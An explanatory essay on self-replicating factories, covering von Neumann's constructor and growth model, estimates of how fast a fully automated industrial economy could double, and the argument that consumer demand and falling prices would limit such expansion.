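# Self-replicating factories and consumer demand: who would build them, and could one actor surge ahead?

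## What a self-replicating factory is, and how production is decided today

A self-replicating factory is an automated industrial system, on one site or many, that can make all the machines it consists of. An ordinary factory, however modern, grows only when its owner buys machines from other firms and hires people to install and run them. A self-replicating factory could grow by using part of its output to add more of its own machines. The larger factory would then produce even more, so capacity would rise exponentially without more workers.

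The idea of a self-replicating factory dates from the 1940s. It has come back because progress in AI and robotics has led some writers to expect machines that can do most factory, mining and construction work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, argues that there would then be strong economic and military incentives to build factories faster than anyone does now. Whether owners would do so depends partly on markets, since most firms today build what they expect to sell. The mathematician John von Neumann developed two theories that bear on the problem, one about machines and one about economies.

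### A machine that builds its own copy

In the late 1940s von Neumann asked whether a machine could build an exact copy of itself. He found a design that avoids two apparent obstacles. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things people make with it, so one might expect each generation to be simpler than the last. The second is that a machine carrying a full description of itself would apparently have to carry a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann died before finishing the work, and Arthur Burks edited his lectures and manuscript and published them in 1966.

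The design has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that holds a coded description of a machine. The control unit first has the copying unit duplicate the tape, then has the building unit assemble the machine described on the tape from loose parts. Finally, it attaches the duplicate tape to the new machine and releases them. If the tape describes the building, copying and control units, the result is a second complete machine with its own tape, ready to repeat the process.

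The machine avoids the endless regress by using the tape in two ways. The building unit interprets the tape as instructions, while the copying unit duplicates it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, identifies this dual use as the fundamental point. Both uses are necessary. According to *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), a constructor without the copying step can still build its double, but the double has no description to work from and cannot reproduce unless someone supplies a new one.

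Von Neumann also noticed that the tape could describe an extra machine of any kind alongside the other units, so each cycle would yield a copy and a by-product. For industry, the by-product is what matters. The engineer Ralph Merkle, in a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), remarked that a device that could only copy itself would have little value. He said the value lies in making almost anything cheaply, and self-copying is a means to that low cost.

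This was a result in logic, and it left out most of the engineering problems. Von Neumann assumed a practically unlimited supply of finished parts floating around the machine, whereas a real factory would have to make them from ore. He also left the question of energy for later.

### An economy that expands by using its own products

Von Neumann had by then already studied growth of a similar kind in a whole economy. Von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, which first appeared in German in 1937, imagined an economy that makes its goods chiefly out of other goods. Steel goes into machines, and machines go into making steel. The model consists of a list of processes, each of which takes in certain quantities of goods at the start of a period and yields certain quantities at the end. Von Neumann looked for a state in which everything grows by the same factor $\alpha$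 in each period, which requires, for every good $j$,

$$\alpha \sum_i a_{ij}x_i \le \sum_i b_{ij}x_i .$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the amount of good $j$ that process $i$ uses up, $b_{ij}$ is the amount it yields, and $x_i$ is the intensity at which it runs. In words, this period's output has to cover the next period's larger inputs. He proved that a solution always exists and that the available techniques alone determine the growth factor.

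Suppose one process wears out a machine in a year and yields four tonnes of steel, and another turns one tonne of steel into one machine. An economy that begins the year with one machine and two tonnes of steel ends it with two machines and four tonnes. Both goods have doubled, so $\alpha$ is 2, and no other mix of the two gives faster steady growth. Together the processes reproduce the machines and steel they use up, though neither process can do this alone.

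This calculation gives a maximum growth rate, now known as the von Neumann growth rate. It assumes, as von Neumann stated, that labour and natural resources can expand without limit and that the economy reinvests all income above the necessities of life. Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model doesn't distinguish between producers and consumers. It treats workers' food as an input, like coal. The model therefore has no consumers who could decide they have enough goods. If the economy makes too much of something, its price drops to zero and the rest of the economy keeps growing.

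The modern idea of a self-replicating factory combines the two. Its processes supply each other's inputs, as in the growth model, and machines and stored designs do what people do now, as in the constructor. Robots that could do any industrial job would make the assumption about labour nearly realistic, but not the assumption about reinvestment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges in passing that "Not all income would necessarily be reinvested, of course", and much of the disagreement about what automated industry would do is about how much this matters.

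### One machine or a network of machines

Freitas and Merkle distinguish two ways machinery could replicate. In unit replication, a single device builds a copy of itself from the material around it, roughly as a bacterium does. In the factory model, a population of specialised machines collectively makes every kind of machine in the population, although no machine can copy itself. For example, a lathe cannot make another lathe by itself, but a steelworks, a foundry, a chip plant, a power station and enough lathes and assembly robots might together make all of these things, including the lathes.

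Human industry already replicates in this collective sense. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who wrote up a design for a self-growing lunar factory from a NASA summer study, observed that the world's industrial economy produces all the kinds of machines it uses. But people run the machines, repair them and carry things between them. A self-replicating factory would do without those people, and it might be small enough for one owner to hold. Freitas and Zachary called the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy unknown.

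### Closure, seed and doubling time

Closure is the share of a system's parts, materials, energy and control that it can supply for itself. Freitas and Zachary write that full closure requires a system to make every part it needs, in sufficient quantity and fast enough. They cite studies of space manufacturing that put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent of the material needed. They call the remainder "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

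Closing the last gap can be difficult because a machine that makes the missing part has parts of its own, some of which may be missing too. Freitas and Zachary consider how many new parts each item on the list of missing parts adds, on average. If the average is one or more, the list never ends. If it is less than one, the list ends but may be long. At an average of 0.9, the final list is ten times as long as the original.

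The seed is the initial stock of machines from which the system grows, and the doubling time is how long the system takes to build a copy of itself. With full closure and a doubling time of one year, a seed of one unit grows to 2 units after one year, 4 after two years, and 1,024 after ten. The tenth year adds 512 units, one more than the previous nine years combined. With a doubling time of two years, the same seed grows to only 32 units after ten years.

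If closure is slightly incomplete, and the system can make only 96 tonnes of each 100-tonne unit, the owner has to buy 4 tonnes of parts in the first year and 2,048 tonnes in the tenth. Growth soon drops to the outside supplier's pace unless the supplier can also double its output every year or the owner has stockpiled an enormous quantity of parts. A factory with 96 per cent closure is therefore much further from self-replication than it sounds.

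### Automation today

A factory can run without workers and still be unable to replicate itself. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026), a paper on self-producing systems, gives the example of a car factory, which makes cars but not more factories. Even if the owner fully automates the plant, its presses, paint lines and robots still have to be made elsewhere.

The same goes for the most ambitious plants companies have recently announced. Foundry Robotics, an American start-up, has raised $100 million for what it describes as the country's first fully autonomous factory for assembling complex products, according to *Америка строит «первую полностью автономную фабрику»* (2026), a Russian technology report. The factory's robotic cells are meant to assemble a drone one day and a satellite component the next. This flexible automation would not bring the plant any closer to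 building a second plant.

Factories in which robots help make robots come closer to self-replication. The Japanese firm Fanuc opened one in January 1981. According to Freitas and Merkle, it failed commercially and shut, and Fanuc tried again in 1998 with a plant where robots assemble robots of their own type from supplied parts. The latest example is a plant in Liuzhou, China, with capacity for 10,000 industrial humanoid robots a year, which opened on 12 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). Its owner, UBTECH Robotics, advertises it under the slogan "robots build robots". The company's own robots load, sort and carry, but special-purpose automation, robot arms and human workers still do much of the precision assembly, according to *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, a report in the Turkish newspaper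 Sözcü. The plant also relies on outside suppliers for parts. A UBTECH vice-president, quoted in Antena 3's *Roboți care construiesc roboți*, called mass production inseparable from China's supply chain. The plant therefore ranks near the bottom of the scale when measured by closure.

Elon Musk claimed in February 2026 that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would become the first "von Neumann machine", according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'* (2026). In August he told investors that SpaceX would build factories on the Moon with the help of robots, but the company has given no detailed plans for those robots, according to The Indian Express' *SpaceX plans to build factories on the Moon, says Elon Musk*. As far as public reporting up to early November 2026 shows, no fully self-replicating industrial system exists.

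### How firms decide what to make

A company that makes washing machines first forecasts how many it can sell, and at what price, then sets production to match. If its present lines cannot meet the expected orders, it considers adding new ones. A production line takes years to earn back its cost, so the company has to forecast sales years ahead before it orders presses and robots.

The demand for those presses and robots exists only because people want washing machines, so economists call it derived demand. Derived demand swings more widely than the demand behind it. A firm that owns 100 machines and replaces the 10 that wear out each year will order 10 if it expects steady sales, twice that if it expects sales to rise by 10 per cent, and none if it expects them to fall by 10 per cent. Makers of capital goods (goods used to make other goods) therefore depend largely on growth in final demand.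 Government purchases of weapons or power stations depend more on budgets and strategy than on consumer demand, but the suppliers still build for an expected order.

This also applies to UBTECH's plant. Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, a Vietnamese report, notes that actual output will depend on customer demand and costs, and MixNews' *В Китае запустили необычную "суперфабрику", где роботы делают гуманоидов* (2026) lists finding real work for thousands of new machines as one of the company's main tests. At the published rate of one robot every ten minutes, the annual figure of 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a working year. Something other than line speed therefore seems to set the annual figure. It could equally be orders, the supply of parts or the four hours of testing that each robot undergoes.

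Even designers of self-replicating systems have taken demand as given. Freitas and Zachary thought their lunar factory should probably grow until its capacity matched current demand, then switch to making useful products, and resume growing when demand rose.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the price falls by 10 per cent and the elasticity is 2, customers buy about 20 per cent more and their total spending rises by 8 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.3, they buy only 3 per cent more, and spending drops by about 7 per cent. Freitas and Zachary describe a loop in which robots make robots, robots become cheaper, customers find more uses for them, and revenue from the larger market funds further automation. This loop weakens unless elasticity is high, because if halving the price of a robot less than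 doubles the number sold, total spending on robots falls with each cycle, even though the number of robots grows.

Satiation is the extreme case, in which people want no more even at a very low price. It is familiar for single goods, since few households would take a third refrigerator even if it were free. Satiation in goods as a whole is a much stronger claim, because money not spent on refrigerators can go toward a larger house or a trip, both of which also depend on factories.

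All output goes either to consumption or to investment, and the reinvestment share is the part that goes into new productive capacity. This share strongly affects how fast a system that can copy itself grows. The seed that grew to 1,024 units in ten years put all its output into copying. If its owners had sold half of the output to consumers each year, the stock would have reached about 58 units, or 2.6 if they had sold nine-tenths (ignoring wear in both cases).

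In a market economy, this share results from separate decisions by households about how much to save, by firms about how much profit to reinvest, and by governments about how much to tax, borrow and build. How much firms reinvest depends on the sales they expect, so weak demand can reduce investment as well as consumption. Von Neumann's model omits this link because it assumes reinvestment from the start.

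Industry today could be limited mainly by the scarcity of workers to build and run factories, or by how much people want to buy at current prices. The two are hard to tell apart because wages are part of the price of every product, so a shortage of workers also raises prices and leads some customers to stop buying. Full automation would separate the two effects. If scarce labour is the main limit, machines that replace workers would remove it, and an owner who could double capacity every year would have reason to keep doing so for a long time. If people already have most of what they would want from factories even at much lower prices, the same owner would double capacity a few times and stop.

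## The view that automated industry will grow as fast as it can copy itself

Some writers think scarce labour is the main limit on industry. They expect that once machines can do all the work, production will grow roughly as fast as factories can build more factories, and they call this self-reinforcing growth an industrial explosion. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, outlines the case. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, supports it with detailed industrial data. Both arrive at a doubling time of about a year, whereas physical output now takes decades to double.

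### Why extra machines bring little growth today

In a workshop with ten workers and ten lathes, an eleventh lathe is useful as a spare, but a twentieth adds almost nothing. Whole economies have a similar problem. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models of full automation, starts from the finding that capital can replace labour only to a limited degree today. An economy can keep adding machines but can't manufacture workers, so growth in developed countries has depended on technology that makes each worker more productive, by about 2 per cent a year. Epoch AI's review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, also identifies labour as probably the only key input that can't readily grow in step with the economy.

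This changes if a machine can do whatever a worker does. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, output is

$$Y = AK + BL .$$

Here $K$ is the number of machines, $L$ the number of workers, $B$ the output of one worker, and $A$ the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The thousandth machine adds as much output as the first because it no longer needs a worker beside it. If owners put a share $s$ of the machines' output into new machines, and a fraction $d$ of all machines wears out each year, the number of machines grows at the rate $sA - d$, however many there already are. If better designs raise $A$, growth speeds up.

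This could happen even if machines replaced workers in only part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which machines can replace workers in making capital goods but not consumer goods. The stock of machines can then grow explosively while the slow improvement of human work holds back consumption. This is possible in their model because owners save a fixed share of output. The model does not explain why anyone would go on building machines that add so little to what people consume.

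### How fast capital can reproduce itself

The maximum speed depends mostly on how much capital it takes to produce a year's output. Suppose the machines and buildings in an economy, $K$, are worth $v$ years of output, after paying for materials and energy. Annual output is then $K/v$. If a fraction $d$ of the capital wears out each year and owners reinvest everything, the capital stock changes at the yearly rate

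$$\dot K = \frac{K}{v} - dK ,$$

and dividing by $K$ gives the growth rate

$$g = \frac{1}{v} - d .$$

This is the von Neumann growth rate for an economy with only one kind of good, and $1/v$ is Trammell and Korinek's $A$.

If $v = 1.2$ and $d = 0.1$, plant worth \$120 million makes \$100 million of new machinery a year. The owners use \$12 million to replace worn-out machinery and add the other \$88 million, which is 73 per cent of the original plant. Since new machines start working during the year, growth compounds, and the stock doubles in $\ln 2 / 0.73$ years, or about 11 months.

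The doubling time is much more sensitive to $v$ than to $d$. Doubling $v$ to 2.4 lengthens it to about 2.2 years, while doubling $d$ to 0.2 lengthens it only to 13 months. Estimating how fast automated industry could grow therefore requires a good figure for the capital it needs.

### Replacing one number with 398 industries

No single $v$ fits all of industry. A power station needs far more capital per dollar of sales than a machine shop does, and machine shops can't run without power stations. Binder handles this with the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. They let him distinguish 398 industries. For each one he works out the materials it uses per dollar of output, the equipment and buildings it needs, and the yearly cost of replacing what wears out.

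Let $x$ be the list of every industry's output. If all industries grow at the same rate $g$ and nobody consumes anything, then

$$x = Mx + Wx + gCx ,$$

where $M$ contains the material requirements, $W$ the replacement of worn-out capital, and $C$ the capital requirements. The left side is everything that industry makes. The right side is where it all goes: materials, replacements and new capacity. With one industry, the equation reduces to $1/v - d$. With 398, only one value of $g$ allows every industry to have positive output, and it comes with one particular mix of industries. That value is the von Neumann growth rate.

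The mix of output is very different from that of the present US economy. Machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. Consumer goods mostly drop out. Binder's growth rate therefore applies to an economy that already has the right machines, and he estimates separately that today's economy would need several years to reach that mix.

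The speed is high partly because making machines takes relatively little capital. FRED's *Capital Share for Manufacturing*, a US government data series, puts capital at 8.5 per cent of the cost of making industrial machinery in 2022. That figure somewhat understates the capital needed, because it leaves out what suppliers use to make the parts the industry buys. The input-output method includes the suppliers' capital.

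Binder calculates the growth rate at four levels of plant use. "Current" is how American plants operate now. "Full production" removes idle machine time from existing shifts. "Emergency" means running day and night, as in a war, with stops only for maintenance. The last column is a theoretical limit with no stops. He expects an automated economy to operate between the last two levels. The rates below are per year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

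| Assumption added | Current | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The bottom row corresponds to doubling times of about 18 months at current use, 14 months at emergency use and nine months at the theoretical limit. These figures assume that owners reinvest everything. Binder's allowance for consumption roughly halves most of the growth rates.

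#### Robots and computing

The second row assumes that a robot body costs \$30,000 and, by working around the clock, does the work of about four full-time employees. It also assumes that one eight-chip server can do the thinking of 130 workers. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the emergency rate drops by two-fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a later article for general readers, writes that a tenfold increase would not affect the growth rate significantly, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

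The computing figure is also very uncertain because it rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. The tenfold test doesn't reach the upper end of that range. In reply to a reader, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, though he expects they would soon fall.

#### Mining and fuel

Metals matter less than one might expect. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would mean mining about as much copper again from poorer rock. Binder estimates this would take 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne. Iron, which a fast-growing economy needs in much larger amounts, is abundant. Binder puts the combined effect of poorer ores at about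 0.02 a year.

Fuel is the bigger problem. Binder estimates that building a second capital stock as large as today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of about 1,500 billion that remain recoverable. That isn't enough oil to build an economy five times today's size. Coal could power it, but would severely harm the climate. The third row of the table accounts for fuel only by doubling the capital that mining and drilling require. When Binder instead models a fully electric economy at projected 2030 costs, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, before accounting for construction lags. He agrees with a reader that four hours of storage is too little. His later article gives a better estimate for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, with a doubling time closer to two years than one.

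#### Construction lags

A factory that takes a year to build produces nothing in the meantime, and the cost of waiting rises with the growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a one-industry example in its third part. If growth without delay would be $k$, and new capital takes $\tau$ years to come into use, then today's additions come from the smaller economy of $\tau$ years ago. The growth rate has to satisfy

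$$g = k e^{-g\tau} .$$

With $k = 0.79$ and a half-year delay, $g$ is about 0.59. The full model gives 0.58 when all capital takes half a year.

For the table, Binder assumes an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Builders add materials gradually, so an average lag of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. That is within the present range, since most factories take one to two years to build and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Lags of this length slow growth considerably but do not prevent it.

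#### Other countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Germany has the lowest rate, 0.39 a year, which means a doubling time of 1.8 years, while Japan has 0.50 and France 0.68. He excludes Ireland, where multinationals' accounting inflates output, and Britain, where the capital data look faulty. The other 16 average 0.54, the same as the United States on this coarser method.

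The similarity supports the arithmetic, since one rich country's factories shouldn't need far more capital than another's, but it doesn't show whether those factories could run without people. Binder found no reliable data for China, which has the most manufacturing. He expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

### A rougher route to the same figure

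In what Forethought describes as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin before robots can replace manual workers. At first, AI systems would direct people, for example by watching through a worker's phone and giving advice in real time. They guess that this could double the output of each worker, that better management could triple the output of firms, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

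Robots would gradually take over the physical work, until networks of factories could reproduce themselves without people. In a third stage, the machinery would become very small, since small things can copy themselves faster. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

For the second stage, Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. The first is a simple version of Binder's calculation. US manufacturers produced \$2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with \$5.4 trillion of capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they have. In the formula above, $v$ is about 2.1, and with 10 per cent annual wear the doubling time is 1.8 years. Forethought reduces this to one year or less by assuming that very capable AI managers would make the same capital two to four times as productive. The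 one-year figure depends more on this assumption than on the data.

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the time it takes to build complex factories and the cost of labour, which is roughly half the total cost. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the labour cost. The ratio also covers only manufacturers' own capital, but power stations and mines would have to grow as well.

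The second estimate is of how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about \$40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do \$240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs \$100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar then explain why a doubling time of five months is too short. Today's price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If robots double every year, factories must too, and the charge per robot rises about tenfold. Building quickly also costs more. These corrections raise the doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human office work lower it to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

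A more basic problem than factory costs is that the \$240,000 is the price of labour while labour is scarce. The first robots could earn that much, but by the hundred-millionth, robots would have driven down the price of the work they do. A short payback time is therefore a good reason to expect a rush to build the first robots, but a poor guide to how long the rush would last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes this in passing, saying that outside capital would flood into robots "until the market saturates".

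The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Davidson and Hadshar's wording also varies, from about a year in the main text to "a few years" at one point in the appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. They cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents for a two-year doubling, but all three grew that fast because customers were buying them.

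### What low investment shows

None of these growth rates depends on consumer demand. One might object that firms could invest far more today but don't because they can already make everything they expect to sell.

Binder replies that firms have little reason to invest more today because nobody would be available to staff extra factories or use extra machines. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out capital. If the owners of the illustrative economy above also consumed four-fifths of their \$100 million, they would reinvest \$20 million, spend \$12 million of it on replacements, and expand by less than 7 per cent. In Binder's account, the shortage of workers would keep investment low even if people wanted vastly more goods, and robots that could staff the factories would remove that limit.

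The history of American industry lends this some support. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder repeats the free-labour calculation with tables going back to 1947 and finds that the calculated growth rate has more than halved since then. He attributes the decline to firms replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed for each tonne of steel. Firms do this when workers are expensive and hard to find.

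But some of Binder's own evidence suggests that demand already limits some production, even while labour is scarce. In the table above, going from current operation to full production raises the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.77 without any extra shifts, by using machines that now stand idle while the plant is staffed. These machines seem more likely to be idle for lack of orders or materials than for lack of workers. Binder also predicts that when an automation boom pushes up the price of goods, "idle and underused factories" will produce more because it will pay better. If so, they are idle now at least partly because buyers won't pay enough. This unused capacity is small compared with the growth he has in mind, so it doesn't refute him.

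Even if Binder is entirely right about workers, his argument only removes an objection. It shows that we can't infer from today's investment how much people would buy if goods were much cheaper. They might buy three times as much, or a hundred times. Growth models don't help much here because they usually assume that people always want to consume more. Trammell and Korinek note that if technology keeps improving, saving could fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth only if people became much less willing, as they got richer, to give up consumption now for more later.

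Binder gives a direct reason to expect strong demand. Bringing everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions. The people with these unmet needs would also need the money to pay. But a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings, which would take about five and a half years once the automated economy was under way, if half of output went to consumers and output doubled every 20 months, as Binder estimates for that share. Forethought expects roughly the same increase from AI-directed human workers, before any factory can copy itself. Unmet need could therefore justify building a great deal of automated industry, but it could not by itself keep that industry doubling for decades.

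Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* disagreed about whether such growth would need consumer demand. One asked who would be buying a car every other day if the economy doubled every month. Another replied, by analogy, that someone building automated factories on an alien planet need not care whether the native animals want the products. When pressed on what would happen if humans stayed in control, the second commenter suggested arms races, or attempts to remake the world to fit a religion or ideology. The first answered that these were special scenarios, not the normal extension of current economics.

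The sceptic has the stronger argument about consumer markets, because the defence replaces consumers with an owner who wants factories for some other purpose. Binder's article relies on a similar step when it predicts that companies and countries would reinvest most of their output to stay competitive with one another. That may well be true, but input-output tables can't support a claim about how rivals would behave.

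### What the growth rates take for granted

Vasco Grilo (2026), a commentator on AI forecasts, makes a related criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Introducing an interview with Binder, he writes that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair, because the calculations give a maximum growth rate that holds if certain premises are true, and some of those premises are much more likely to be true than others.

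The first is that machines can do all the work. Binder argues that a few exceptions would matter less than people think. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. By then, he expects, machines would be able to do the last task as well. This argument assumes that people can switch to whatever job remains, so it is much weaker if the job is maintaining chip-making equipment and the people available are drivers and shop assistants.

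One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that the chip industry could double its most advanced production every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, and that he was describing an economy already equipped for fast growth. The reader was not convinced, and questioned whether any amount of money could quickly expand such a complicated industry with such long lead times. Like the lunar factory's "vitamin parts", a shortage of chips could delay everything else despite their small share of the capital.

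The likelihood of full automation remains a matter of judgement. Trammell and Korinek decline to give probabilities. Epoch AI sees about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same fruit-fly comparison as Forethought but add, "We're not confidently saying the material economy would grow this fast". They point out that industry, unlike fruit flies, has to deal with property rights and planning approval.

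Binder's second premise is that technology does not improve after automation. He considers this cautious, and it probably is for the early years. Today's factories have offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that robots would not need. They also use machines built to last 30 years, when cheaper, shorter-lived ones would make more sense if the capital stock doubled every year. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that adapting existing and older methods to cheap robot labour would raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. He is confident about the gains from eliminating offices but less so about the rest, and he did not recalculate the effects of resource depletion.

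Over a longer period, the same premise becomes optimistic, because an economy with frozen technology could not double indefinitely. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy that needs some resource in fixed supply, which they call land. Without technical progress, each additional machine has less land to work with, and growth eventually stops. Growth continues if technology improves, and if land receives 5 per cent of income, automation makes the long-run growth rate more than ten times as high as before. They don't expect a hard limit soon, since humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. Binder expects new technology to make his assumption outdated within a few doublings.

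A more general worry is that these models are being applied far from the conditions they were made for. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and explosive growth, one participant observed that economists choose simplifications that do little harm in ordinary circumstances, but that some may become harmful when growth is many times faster. Leaving out the customer is one such simplification. It matters little when military planners use input-output tables to estimate how quickly a country could rearm, but much more when private owners decide whether to build.

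In his third premise, Binder measures growth in physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because automated production would make goods so cheap that today's prices would lose their meaning. This is the right choice for estimating how many houses or drones an economy could build, but those owners would invest based on what their products will be worth. In the illustrative economy that grows at 0.73 a year, an owner's stock of machines slightly more than doubles in 12 months. If the price of machines halves in that time relative to land, or whatever else the owner wants to buy, the owner is only about 4 per cent richer. The owner would then have much less reason to reinvest, even though physical growth was just as fast.

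Binder writes in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". But an economist could accept full automation and still expect growth to slow if the price of the machines' output falls faster than owners can add machines.

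## The view that firms build only what they can sell

An owner who can double a factory every year still has to find buyers for what it makes. As output grows, its price falls, and at some point another machine would cost more than it could ever earn. On this view, a firm that wants profit would stop expanding there, even if self-replicating factories worked. Such factories would bring the firm to that point sooner and might let it grow larger before stopping.

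### How far prices can fall

Suppose an appliance sells for \$100 because that is what it costs to make in factories staffed by people. A new automated plant can make it for \$25, including an ordinary return on the money invested. Firms with automated plants earn an extra \$75 on each appliance, so they build more plants. To sell the larger output, they have to lower the price. Once the price falls to \$25, another plant would earn no more than the same money could earn elsewhere, so firms stop building.

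How much output has grown by then depends on the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$. If the elasticity is the same at every price,

$$\frac{Q_1}{Q_0} = \left(\frac{P_0}{c}\right)^{\varepsilon} ,$$

where $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are output at the start and end, $P_0$ is the starting price and $c$ is the cost of making one unit. The price here starts at four times unit cost, so output rises 2-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 4-fold at 1 and 16-fold at 2. If plants double every year, the boom lasts one, two or four years.

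At an elasticity of 0.5, the industry earns less as it grows. A million appliances at \$100 bring in \$100 million. To sell two million, firms have to cut the price to \$25, which halves revenue to \$50 million and only just covers the cost of \$25 per appliance. Competing firms would still expand, because a small firm's extra output barely moves the price, and each firm would rather earn the \$75 profit on another appliance sold at \$100 than leave it to a rival.

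A firm that owned the whole industry would stop expanding sooner. At an elasticity of 1 or less, it would not expand at all, since producing more would raise its costs without raising its revenue. At an elasticity of 2, it would maximize profit by charging \$50 and producing four times the original output, a quarter of what competing firms would produce.

The weak point in this example is the assumption that unit cost stays at \$25. Part of that cost is machinery, which would become cheaper if machines could make more machines. Suppose that machinery accounts for \$15 and that energy, materials and land account for the other \$10. If machinery became free, unit cost would fall to \$10. If the cost of energy, materials and land then fell by three-quarters, unit cost would fall to \$2.50. The table gives the total rise in output in each case.

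| Price elasticity | Unit cost stays at \$25 | Unit cost falls to \$10 | Unit cost falls to \$2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 3.2-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 1 | 4-fold | 10-fold | 40-fold |
| 2 | 16-fold | 100-fold | 1,600-fold |

Cheaper machines increase output enormously if demand is elastic, but rather little if it isn't. At an elasticity of 0.5, even the largest cost reduction gives fewer than three doublings of output. Once the price has fallen to cost, output can keep doubling every year only if unit cost falls each year by three-quarters at an elasticity of 0.5, by half at 1, or by 29 per cent at 2.

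Energy, land and materials therefore set a floor under prices, and writers disagree about how low it is. Dercuano, an online collection of engineering notes, compares self-replicating machinery to a brewer's yeast, which nobody counts as part of the brewery's wealth because more is always available. According to Dercuano, energy would stop being a serious limit once the machines can make solar cells that return enough energy, and very small machines would need little material. Land, knowledge and labour would still be limits, though full automation would largely remove the need for labour. But the floor could rise as industry grows. Binder's figures for poorer ores and scarcer oil suggest this, and land gets more expensive as more factories compete for it.

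A better objection is that the owner of a general-purpose factory could switch to boats or prefabricated houses when appliances stopped being profitable. Expansion would end only when the price of everything the factory could make had fallen to cost. The limit therefore depends on the elasticity of demand for factory goods as a whole, and so on whether people's wants run out. The elasticity of a single product, measured when its price moved by a few per cent, is a poor guide to what people would buy at a quarter or a fortieth of today's prices.

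### Who profits from a machine that can copy itself

A firm could try to escape the glut by selling the machines and letting customers decide what to make. This works for ordinary machine tools, but a customer who buys a self-copying machine can become a competitor. If each machine copies itself once a year, a customer who buys one could have 32 after five years and sell the spares for little more than the cost of materials and energy.

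Ronald Coase described a milder version of this problem in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972). Suppose a machine costs \$50,000 to make, one customer would pay \$1 million for it, and another would pay only \$400,000. The seller wants to charge the first customer \$1 million and then lower the price for the second, but the first customer expects the price cut and waits. With many customers, each willing to pay slightly less than the one before, the same expectation can push the price down towards \$50,000 from the start, even with a single seller.

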